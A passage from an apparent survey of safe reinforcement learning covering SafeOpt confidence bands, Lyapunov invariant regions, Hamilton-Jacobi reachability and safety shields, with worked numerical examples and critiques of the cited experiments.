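Here t is the number of readings, and B is an upper bound on the norm of the safety function, which measures how large and wiggly the function is relative to the kernel. γ_t is the most information that t readings could give about the function. If B = 1, γ_t = 5, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, then t/δ is 2,000. Its logarithm is about 7.6, and the cube of that logarithm is about 439, so β_t is about 659,000. The band then extends about 812 standard deviations in each direction.

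In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives a band of about 1.4 standard deviations. With the wider band, the rover could hardly have moved. The 25-degree threshold allows a climb of about 47 cm per metre. To certify a step that looked perfectly flat with that band, the rover would have had to estimate the height difference with a standard deviation below 0.6 mm, but the experiment assumed an error of 7.5 cm in each reading.

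The guarantee of finishing after a finite number of readings is just as weak in practice. Suppose 100 states are safely reachable, and the noise's standard deviation and the required accuracy are both 0.1. Even if γ_t never rises above 5, the theorem guarantees a complete safe set only after about four trillion readings. The rover might finish far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

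Turchetta and colleagues say they chose a narrower band to show that a less conservative setting can be safe in practice. They aim for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. Even this standard is loose, because if the model is exactly right, the true value still falls more than 1.4 standard deviations below a single prediction about 8% of the time. Most of the squares a rover crosses are well above the threshold, so a wrong band rarely leads to an accident. The good result on Mars is evidence about this narrow band on this terrain, and the theorem does not cover it.

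Much of the gap comes from loose mathematics, and later work has closed most of it. A formula that Bottero and colleagues take from research published in 2017 gives a multiplier of

B + R√(2(ln(e/δ) + γ_t)),

where R limits the noise. With the same assumed values and R = 1, the band extends about 5.2 standard deviations instead of 812. A rover could work with a band of this width, but whoever sets it still has to know B.

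### A number nobody knows how to find

Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when the band is too narrow. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants set the band's width by a rule of thumb, such as multiplying the standard deviation by 2, 3 or 4. They generated 100 random functions and 10,000 sets of noisy readings for each, then drew a band of two standard deviations for each set. On average, at least part of the true function fell outside the band in about 27% of the data sets, although the rate varied widely between functions.

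They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function:

| Band | Runs with an unsafe measurement |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, true norm | 0 |
| Valid formula, norm set too low | 1,338 |

The last two rows used δ = 0.01, so at most about 100 of the 10,000 runs should have failed. With the wrong norm, 13 times that many did. The right formula therefore doesn't guarantee this limit when the norm used in it is wrong.

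Fiedler and colleagues argue that at present nobody can reliably derive B, the limit on the norm, from what engineers know about a motor or a patient, even though mathematicians understand the norm well. If B is set very high, the band may be so wide that the safe set never grows. Users also cannot try out a few values first, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

Their alternative, LoSBO, drops the norm from the safety rule. If y is a reading at s′ and the noise never exceeds E, then a position s is safe whenever

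y − E − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

On the dial, a reading of 0.7 at position 0 with noise of at most 0.1 certifies positions up to 0.6, as before. These positions are certain to be safe, rather than just highly likely to be, as long as L and E are right. The Gaussian process now only helps to choose where to measure, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make one unsafe. But the theorem about complete exploration no longer applies, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw none in their experiments.

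Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm instead. *PACSBO* (2024) replaces the assumed limit with an estimate from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. It also criticizes LoSBO because L and E, like the norm, are unknown, and estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice if they depend on a numerical limit on the norm.

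Both approaches depend on a number that can't be measured directly on the machine, so the objection to LoSBO is right on that point. But L has a plain meaning that the norm lacks. An engineer who knows how quickly a motor heats up can justify a limit on its rate of change. Estimating either number from data still requires an assumption, because all the data come from inside the safe set and the function may be steeper just outside it.

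The rule also needs a measure of distance by which nearby points are similarly safe. Distance along a hillside or between positions on a dial usually works, but differences in the text of a software agent's commands do not. Changing one character in a delete command can make it erase the whole disk instead of one folder. None of these certificates applies to AI agents that write code or operate computers unless someone finds a better measure of distance between their actions.

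### Robots, slippery ground and faster computation

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, used a version of SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a real quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The original algorithm treats safety as a minimum level of performance, which suits a drone badly because a controller that reacts strongly may follow its path closely on average yet overshoot or demand more than the motors can deliver. Their version therefore uses separate functions for performance and for each safety limit, and a setting must meet every limit. It can also apply what it learned at one flying speed to another. They report that it tuned the drone quickly and kept within the safety limits.

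Fiedler and colleagues mention further uses in deep brain stimulation and robot learning. They accept from these successes that a fixed multiplier can work well, but object that nobody can tell beforehand whether a given multiplier is safe for a new machine. A drone with two or three settings to tune is also an easy case, because SafeOpt checks a grid of possible settings. With ten values per setting, three settings give 1,000 combinations, but ten settings give ten billion.

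SafeMDP assumes that every move goes as planned, but a rover on sand or ice can slip. Shinde and colleagues drop this assumption in their method, S.S. Explorer. The robot must know the probability of ending up in each possible place after a move, but it doesn't need to know which places are safe. It may enter new territory only if every place it could land is certified safe and has a way back. If it slips on the way back, it must still land somewhere from which it can return.

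This guarantee applies to a finite set of states. For robots that move through continuous space, Shinde and colleagues use a simpler version that doesn't require the robot to be able to return. The robot should still avoid unsafe states at each moment, but it may get stuck and fail to finish its task. Shinde and colleagues tested their approach in simulations and on a robot arm that handled unfamiliar objects.

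Computing time is also an obstacle, because the time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. Doubling the readings makes an update take about eight times as long. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Each new reading changes only the averages close to it, so the update time doesn't depend on how many readings came before. Their safety proof assumes a known Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, but not a limit on the norm.

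Murali and colleagues' algorithm finished exploring a 40 by 40 map of Mars terrain in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for an older method based on Gaussian processes. It made no unsafe moves, while the older method made one. They also claim to have certified nearly three times as many safe states, but their count of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 squares on the map, so this comparison is unreliable. They acknowledge that their algorithm expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more steps. Its faster computation suits a rover with a slow computer, but the extra steps make it a poor choice where each trial is expensive or wears down the machine.

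## Regions the agent can always be kept inside

A rover can stop on a certified square while its operators decide what to do next, but a car moving at 20 m/s needs distance to stop. If the car is one metre from a wall, it has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent it. For machines like this, a safe set must exclude both harmful states and states from which harm is unavoidable.

Control engineers use invariant regions to keep an agent safe. An invariant region is a set of states in which the agent always has some action that keeps it inside the set. If the region contains no harmful states, an agent that starts there can avoid them for as long as it runs.

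Engineers have two main ways of finding such a region. One is to take a particular policy and look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step under that policy, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. The other is reachability analysis, which starts from the failure states and works backwards to find every state from which some policy avoids them.

### A quantity that falls at every step

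Suppose x measures how far a machine is from its resting position, and that under the current policy it changes at each step by the rule

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5x³,

where x⁺ is the next value. From 0.9, the machine moves to about 0.81, 0.68, 0.49 and 0.31, and keeps getting closer to 0. From 1.1, it moves to about 1.22 and 1.51 and never comes back.

The Lyapunov function W(x) = x² is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else. At each step, the rule multiplies x by 0.5 + 0.5x², which is less than 1 whenever |x| < 1. So W falls at every step from any nonzero starting point between −1 and 1, and x converges to 0.

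A level set contains all the states where W is at most some chosen level. If W falls everywhere in a level set, the machine cannot leave it, because W would have to rise on the way out. Every level set inside |x| < 1 is therefore an invariant region. It is also a region of attraction, meaning the machine stays inside and settles towards its resting point. To prove this, an engineer only has to check one step from each state, rather than follow every possible run for ever.

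The rule may be slightly wrong. Suppose the true next value can differ from the formula by up to 0.18|x|. Each step then multiplies the size of x by at most 0.68 + 0.5x². This factor is below 1 only if x² < 0.64, so the certified region shrinks to |x| < 0.8. If new measurements halve this error bound, the condition becomes x² < 0.82 and the certified region widens to about |x| < 0.91, even though the machine's behavior hasn't changed.

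Under this policy the region can never extend past 1, however much the engineers learn. A better policy can raise that limit. If the motor adds a push of −0.2x at each step, the rule becomes 0.3x + 0.5x³, and the machine returns from anywhere up to about 1.18.

### Learning without leaving the region

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, built a learning algorithm that enlarges the region in both ways. The agent starts with a rough model of the machine, a Lyapunov function, and a policy that is safe in some small region. A Gaussian process estimates how the machine departs from the rough model, and its error band gives the highest plausible value of W after each action. Each round has five steps:

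1. Adjust the policy to improve performance, with a penalty for states where W might not fall.
2. On a grid of states, find the largest level set in which W falls even in the worst plausible case. The fall has to exceed a small margin, which covers the states between the grid points.
3. List the state–action pairs in this level set after which the machine would still be inside it, again in the worst plausible case.
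4. Go to the listed pair with the widest error band, take the action and record where the machine ends up.
5. Update the Gaussian process.

An experimental action is allowed to raise W. If the certified region is |x| < 0.8, a machine at 0.5 can try a push that takes it to 0.7, because the policy will bring it back to the resting point from there. The agent therefore always has a way back, a property that Moldovan and Abbeel had to impose as a separate condition.

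A suitable Lyapunov function can be hard to find. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using the system's energy if it is mechanical. In their experiment, they used the policy's expected future cost, which falls as the machine approaches the goal if every time step spent away from the goal has a cost. A poorly chosen function may certify only part of the safe region.

For an idealised version of the algorithm, they prove three guarantees that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

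- The certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction.
- No measurement takes the machine out of the true region.
- After a finite number of measurements, exploration is complete in the same sense as for SafeMDP, but only as far as the given Lyapunov function allows.

Like SafeMDP's, the proof needs a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the norm, here for the unknown part of the machine's behaviour.

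The idealised algorithm must find the policy with the largest certifiable region in every round, which is too hard to compute, so the practical version lacks the third guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues also fixed the band's multiplier at 2 in their experiment to speed up learning. As in the Mars test of SafeMDP, the theorem does not cover a band this narrow.

The experiment used a simulated pole that a motor had to keep upright. The motor was too weak to recover the pole beyond a certain angle, and the rough model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pole had never fallen. This is encouraging evidence for the narrow band, but it comes from one simulated machine whose state consists of an angle and a speed.

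### Turning a budget into a one-step test

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Lyapunov functions to keep an agent within a cost budget. The budget applies to a whole run, but the agent has to choose one action at a time. Their Lyapunov function gives each state an allowance for the cost still to come. It has to meet two conditions:

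- At the start of the run, W is no higher than the budget.
- In every state x, cost(x) + E[W(x⁺)] ≤ W(x).

Any policy that meets the second condition in every state has an expected total cost of at most the starting value of W, so it stays within the budget.

Chow and colleagues construct W from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and the baseline's runs average 20 steps and a total cost of 0.4. That leaves 0.6 of the budget unused, or 0.03 per step. W can then be the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.03 for each expected remaining step, which equals 1 at the start.

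Later in the run, the agent is in a state with no immediate cost, where W is 0.5, and it could take a shortcut. W drops to 0.3 if the shortcut works and rises to 1.5 if it fails. With a 10% chance of failure, the average W afterward is 0.42, so the agent may take the shortcut. With a 20% chance, the average is 0.54, so it may not.

This construction avoids the hand-designed functions that Chow and colleagues criticize in earlier Lyapunov methods. But W limits only the average cost and no longer keeps the agent inside a region. The one-step test also depends on the probability of failure, which a learning agent has to estimate.

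Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted policies include the best one if the baseline is close enough to it, though they acknowledge that this condition is hard to check. They report that their algorithms balanced performance and the budget better than earlier methods did on simulated two-dimensional planning tasks.

### Working backwards from failure

A car that brakes at a steady rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If a wall is d metres away, the car can avoid it as long as v² ≤ 2ad. With a = 5 m/s² and d = 10 m, any speed up to 10 m/s is safe. If a wet road might reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the limit is about 8.9 m/s. A car travelling at 9.5 m/s can stop in time if it brakes at 5 m/s², but will hit the wall if it brakes at only 4 m/s².

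Few machines have such a simple formula. Reachability analysis can find the region on a grid of states instead:

1. Start with every state that is not itself a failure.
2. Remove each state in which no action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states. "Certain" means for every disturbance, such as a gust or a slippery patch, within assumed bounds.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

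For the car, the first pass removes the states in which it is about to hit the wall. The next pass removes the states that lead to those, and so on back to the curve v² = 2ad. The remaining states form the largest invariant region that contains no failures.

The Hamilton-Jacobi version also calculates how much room is left. Let l(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values for failures. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have from x onwards, if the controller does as well as possible against the worst disturbances. In discrete steps, it satisfies

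V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_w V(x⁺) },

where u is the controller's action and w is the disturbance. A computer can set V equal to l everywhere and apply this formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. In continuous time, the formula becomes a differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, which gives the method its name.

The safe set consists of the states where V is at least 0. For a car approaching a wall, V = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the car's speed and a is its braking deceleration. With worst-case braking of 4 m/s², a car 10 metres away at 6 m/s can stop with 5.5 metres to spare. At 10 m/s, V is −2.5 because the car would need another 2.5 metres to stop.

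### Taking over at the boundary

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) combines this value with any learning algorithm. While V is above 0, the learner can take any action. When V reaches 0, a safe controller takes over and applies the action that raises V the most in the worst case. The learner regains control once the machine is back inside the region. This works because the machine moves continuously, so it has to cross the boundary to leave.

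One experiment tested the method on a real quadrotor learning to fly up and down between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The safety calculation assumed that unexplained forces could change the drone's acceleration by at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The learning algorithm started with all its settings at zero, so it let the drone fall. Near the floor, the safe controller applied full thrust.

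The safe controller had to intervene repeatedly for about 40 seconds. This slowed the learning, because the algorithm could learn little about its own commands while another controller was flying. After a minute, the drone had not crashed and was roughly following its target path, which came within 10 cm of the floor. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, points out that the safety analysis treated the drone as a simple point mass.

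### When the data contradict the model

The limit of 1.5 m/s² was a cautious guess. In *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (2014), Akametalu and colleagues derived the limits from data instead. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they used a Gaussian process to estimate the range of disturbances from earlier observations, then calculated V for that range. Fisac and colleagues build on this work, and in their version the assumed range at each state is a 95% error band. The safe set tends to grow at the next calculation if new data narrow the band, and it shrinks if the data show larger disturbances.

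A new calculation can take seconds or minutes, and a drone can crash in less time. Fisac and colleagues therefore added a check that runs between calculations. It uses the latest data to estimate the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the assumed range. If this probability drops below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if V is well above 0. The learner immediately loses access to part of its region and regains it if confidence in the model recovers.

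Fisac and colleagues prove that retreating can help even though the safe controller still relies on the V from the doubtful model. For any level α of at least 0, the states where V is at least α also form an invariant region, as long as the assumed range is right along that region's edge.

Suppose the last two metres of road before the wall are icy, and the car's model leaves out the ice. A car that always keeps enough room to stop three metres short never touches the ice, so the error doesn't matter. The full check searches between the current state and the boundary for a similar line where the model can be trusted. This takes a lot of computing, so the test flights ran the check only at the current state, which gives a weaker guarantee that covers only what happens next.

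In a second flight, the drone recalculated its safe set after 10 seconds of data, and the new set was too large. The measured disturbances kept approaching the limits of the assumed range, so the safe controller kept the drone from following the target path close to the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the drone recalculated the set again, this time getting one between the earlier two, and the controller stopped intervening.

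SafeOpt never withdraws a certificate, so it cannot correct this kind of mistake. Fisac and colleagues give up the guarantee that the safe set only grows, but their drone could recover from a bad early estimate.

The third test added a fan that the model did not include. The drone stayed away from the disturbed air near the floor when the check was on, but hit the ground several times when it was off. The fan's effect increased gradually as the drone descended, which gave the check time to work. The theory also assumes that disturbances change gradually from one state to the next, so it offers no protection against one that appears suddenly at full strength.

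### Why these regions stay small

Both methods check a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) needed 60,379 grid states for a point moving along a line, described by only two variables, position and speed. At the same resolution, a point moving in a plane would need about 3.6 billion states, and one moving in three dimensions about 220 trillion. A drone also tilts and turns, which adds more variables.

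Fisac and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving sideways motion to a separate onboard controller, so the safety calculation covered only height and vertical speed. They mention that engineers can sometimes split a larger system into loosely connected parts and analyse each separately.

Cautious assumptions shrink the region further. If the brakes might deliver only 1 m/s² of deceleration, a car 10 metres from the wall can't safely exceed 4.5 m/s, even if the brakes nearly always work much better. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a very demanding confidence level may leave a tiny safe set or none at all. A lower level gives the learner more room but makes the guarantee more likely to be wrong. Their 95% band applies to each state separately, so the disturbance may well lie outside it somewhere along the boundary.

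To handle more variables, researchers train neural networks to estimate V, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* concentrates on methods of this sort. The usual formula for V is unsuitable for step-by-step learning, so these methods often use a discounted version, which Rao and colleagues also adopt:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_u min_w V(x⁺) }.

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. If it is too low, a state can count as safe even when failure is unavoidable. For example, suppose a state has a margin of 1 and its best possible successor is a failure with a value of −0.1. With γ = 0.9, the state's value is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, so it counts as safe. With γ = 0.99, its value is about −0.09, so it correctly counts as unsafe. Rao and colleagues raise γ from 0.85 to 0.99 during training.

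Even with γ close to 1, a neural network only approximates V. If its estimate is too high at one state on the boundary, the agent may leave the region there, so the proof that the region is invariant no longer applies.

Like the certificates from SafeOpt and SafeMDP, these regions do not carry over to AI agents that write code or browse the web. But the same principle applies to those agents: whoever can stop one has to do so while stopping it still helps.

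### A safe set that grows towards the reward

Engineers normally calculate V without regard to the agent's task and add it to the agent as a separate component. Rao and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, instead learn safety and task performance together. Their "unified Bellman operator" is a rule for updating the value Q of an action:

Q = (1 − γ) min{ r, g } + γ min{ r + Q⁺, S }.

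The terms are as follows:

- r is the immediate reward.
- g is the current safety margin, multiplied by a constant K.
- Q⁺ is the expected value of the next state, if the agent then chooses the best action against the worst disturbance.
- S is the safety value of the action under the agent's current policy, also multiplied by K.

The second minimum means that reward cannot make up for an unsafe future. If r is 1 and Q⁺ is 50, this part of the formula gives 51 for a safe action with S = 200, but −3 for an action with S = −3, however large the reward. K has to be big enough that S doesn't also cap the values of safe actions.

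The safe set here contains the states from which the current policy never violates the safety constraints. Because that policy is trained to increase reward, Rao and colleagues expect the safe set to grow first towards higher reward and reach its maximum extent later. They demonstrate this on one simulated task, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward for moving to the right, with safe limits 0.8 metres either side of the track's centre. During training, the safe set expanded towards the right-hand limit first. In theory, its final extent would be the same regardless of the reward.

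This safe set describes what the policy can do safely, but it doesn't confine the agent while it learns. Rao and colleagues state that safety throughout training would also require a safe starting point and a safe way of exploring, and they assume neither. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how a region would grow if the agent could never leave it.

After training, the agents rarely broke the safety limits. Rao and colleagues tested them on 11 simulated tasks, with disturbances that another learning program chose to cause failures. They trained five agents per task and tested each 300 times. On the worst task, the agents broke the limits for an average of 0.03 time steps per episode.

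Rao and colleagues proved that the trained policy is both safe and as good as any safe policy, but their proof covers exact calculations with a finite number of states, not the neural networks in these tests. It also requires a large K. In an exact calculation for the point on a line, K = 20,000 gave the best safe policy. With K = 1,000, the policy was still safe, but its total reward fell short by 5.6 on average. For the neural networks, they used values between 200 and 1,200, depending on the task, because larger values can make training unstable.

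## Shields that block unsafe actions

An invariant region keeps a machine out of harmful states, but some safety rules are about the order or timing of events. For example, a valve may wear out if it switches too often, so its operators want it to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Whether it may close then depends on when it last opened. A shield is a safety filter that can enforce rules like this. A computer generates the shield in advance from a formal statement of the rule and a simplified model of the environment.

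*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to learning agents. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so its guarantee covers any learning algorithm, from the first action onward.

### From a written rule to a list of permitted moves

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. "Never enter the pit" becomes G(¬pit).
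2. They build an abstract model of the environment. It lists everything that might happen after each action, without probabilities, and leaves out details that don't affect the rule.
3. A program treats the rule and the model as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an opponent chooses among the outcomes that the model allows. The program finds the winning region, which contains the states from which the agent can obey the rule for ever, however the opponent plays.
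4. While the agent learns, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep it in the winning region.

As an example, take a robot that can stay put or move one square at a time on this grid, with north at the top:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | floor | floor | floor |
| Row 2 | floor | ice | floor |
| Row 3 | floor | ice | floor |
| Row 4 | floor | pit | floor |

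Moves from a floor square always work. On ice, any action may instead send the robot sliding one square south. The ice in row 3 is outside the winning region, because the robot could slide from there into the pit. The ice in row 2 is outside it too, because the robot could slide from there to row 3.

Suppose the robot is on the west side of row 2 and tries to go east. Moving onto the ice breaks no rule, and neither would a slide to row 3. The shield still blocks the move, because once the robot is on the ice it has no action that is certain to keep it out of the pit. The robot can cross through row 1 instead.

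Alshiekh and colleagues' own example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Half of the valve rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield won't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank, and the valve rule would prevent anyone from closing it sooner.

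Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always enforces the rule if the model is right, and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action would be dangerous whatever the agent did next. A vague model therefore leaves the agent with fewer allowed actions. If the engineers weren't sure which squares in the middle column were icy and had to treat them all as ice, the robot could never cross.

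### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy already trained without the shield. If the agent ranks several actions, the post-posed shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

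When a post-posed shield replaces an action that the agent proposed, designers have to decide what the agent should learn from the proposed action. They can penalise it or give it the reward that the replacement earned.

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learners on four kinds of task:

| Task | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on two grids | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent, or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | Only unshielded robots broke the rules, and shielded ones tended to learn faster |
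| Car driving round a block | Don't hit a wall | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster |
| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not without divers while oxygen is plentiful | The shielded agent kept the rules and scored about as well |
| Water tank | As above | Both kinds of learner found the best policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

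The shields for the grids, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to compute, but these are small problems, and the grid shields used an exact model. Performance also depended on how the agent learned from corrections. On the larger grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path, while the other shielded learners settled on a worse one.

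### Why "at most 1% risk" is hard to enforce

The game ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million chance of sliding rules out the ice just as a one-in-two chance would. Probabilistic shields accept some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. The paper's shield permits every action whose risk is within a threshold, or the least risky actions if none meets it.

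Suppose the robot slides 10% of the time on ice. If it crosses at row 2, it ends up in the pit only if it slides twice in a row, a 1% chance. A shield with a 1% threshold permits this crossing every time. Over 100 crossings, the chance of ending up in the pit at least once grows to 63%, as it did for the rover that kept crossing the ridge.

A shield that limits the risk over the whole run, the obvious remedy, can't have both of the properties that Alshiekh and colleagues proved for theirs. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can make every policy safe while leaving every safe policy unchanged.

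Their proof uses a small environment like this one. An agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the agent's risk of death must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one of the rooms meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always dies. When an agent in the left room heads for the fatal exit, the shield has no way to determine what that agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the agent, it may be interfering with a policy that meets the limit. If it never blocks agents in either room, it fails to stop the policy that always dies.

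A shield therefore has to assume something about the runs that didn't happen. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in those runs. It never interferes with a safe policy but lets some unsafe ones through. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour there. It guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk.

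They get better results with shields that divide up the permitted risk in advance. In the two rooms, such a shield could permit the fatal exit on the left but never on the right. To build one, a program first permits only the safest actions, then goes through a record of what the agent tried to do. It adds each choice to the permitted list if even the worst policy that the list allows would stay within the limit. The order matters because early choices can use up risk that later ones need.

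The program can do this between runs while the agent is learning, but not during a run. Otherwise an agent in either the left or the right room could get permission for that room's fatal exit, so every run would end in death.

One of their tests was a power-management task with a 5% limit and an agent trained without regard to safety:

| Shield | Risk of a bad state | Proposed actions permitted |
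|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 77.1% |
| Limit on each action | 47.9% | 100% |
| Built between runs | 4.7% | 83.9% |
| Built from earlier records | 5.0% | 84.8% |

Limiting each action separately had no effect here. The gain over the classical shield was much larger in a slippery corridor with a 20% limit, where a shield built from earlier records raised the share of permitted actions from 2% to about 97%. On one drone task with an agent that acted at random, the same kind of shield permitted no more actions than the classical one. All these shields require the exact transition probabilities.

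### Carrying a budget from step to step

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a violation budget, which limits the probability that it will break the rule from then on. With each action, the agent proposes a budget for each state it might reach next. The shield accepts the action only if the average of these budgets is no more than the current budget and each one covers the risk that the agent can't avoid from that state.

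Suppose the robot starts with a budget of 2% and crosses the ice at row 2. If it slides to row 3, it faces an unavoidable 10% risk, so that outcome needs a budget of at least 10%. If it gets across, which happens 90% of the time, it can have a budget b with

0.9b + 0.1 × 0.1 ≤ 0.02.

So b is at most about 1.1%, which is enough for one more crossing. After that, only about 0.1% is left, so the shield blocks a third crossing.

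Under some technical conditions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts stays within the limit, and that for every safe policy there is an accepted one that earns nearly as much reward or more. This is consistent with the impossibility result because their shield gets more information from the agent. In the two-room example, the agent would have to declare before entering whether it was assigning its budget to the left room or the right one. Because the shield relies on this information, it can't simply be added to a finished policy that doesn't declare budgets.

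### Shields that learn the probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield also works without exact probabilities. It uses samples to estimate an interval for each probability and assumes the worst values in those intervals. If the robot slides 10 times in 100 tries, a standard 95% interval for the chance of a slide runs from about 5% to 18%. At the upper end, a crossing at row 2 has a risk of about 3%, so a 2% budget doesn't allow any. With 1,000 slides in 10,000 tries, the upper end falls to about 10.6% and the budget allows one crossing. The method uses wider intervals than these, because they all have to contain the true probabilities at once.

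Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shields on a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. They sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times and calculated intervals for the estimated probabilities with 95% confidence overall. Their shields met the required safety level. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often earned high rewards but often failed to meet that level with small or moderate samples. On a slippery version of Pacman, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no robust shield could guarantee the required safety. The safety scores come from batches of only 15 episodes, which could easily miss a small excess of risk, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

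The samples came from a simulator, so the agent needed no protection while collecting them. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead update the shield as the agent explores. They assume that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely each one is. Suppose the risk of an action estimated from the data is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one permits it.

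A robust shield can therefore stop the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is safe. An optimistic shield avoids this problem but exposes the agent to risks that may exceed the limit. SafeOpt uses optimism only to choose which certified point to measure, whereas here the agent acts on optimistic estimates of risk. Brorholt and colleagues' shield also ignores risks the agent has already taken, which keeps it simple but gives it the same weakness as the 1% threshold on the ice.

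Sometimes the agent knows how it moves but not where the obstacles are. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute one shield in advance for each obstacle a robot might encounter. As the robot discovers obstacles, a program combines their shields and removes any state where the combination leaves no permitted action. The shield treats any area the robot has not yet seen as unsafe. The robot stayed safe in every test. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch.

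### What a filter does to learning

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues argue that a filter that overrides an agent's unsafe actions need not reduce the agent's final performance. Earlier research on control systems found that a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, making the machine jerk back and forth as the filter corrects them.

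Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which keeps the agent inside the largest invariant region that contains no failures and changes an action only if that action might take the agent outside it. It also assumes that the agent starts inside this region, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Under these conditions, the agent never fails during training, and any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this type also converges with the filter in place. If the finished policy runs with the same filter, it performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy.

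A learning agent can treat the environment and the shield as a single new environment. Every safe action remains available there, so the agent can still find the best safe policy.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent has to give up the highest-reward behaviour if that behaviour is unsafe. The theorem doesn't cover filters that are stricter than necessary. If a robot's shield treats the whole middle column as ice, the robot will never collect a reward on the east side, however long it trains.

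Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive round a circle without hitting anything. One relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The other simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to bring the car to a safe stop. With the simulating filter, the car had no accidents in five training runs per task. With the neural network's filter, it had some accidents, but fewer than with two methods that used no filter. Final rewards with both filters were at least as high as with those two methods. On the circle task, the car with the simulating filter also learned faster.

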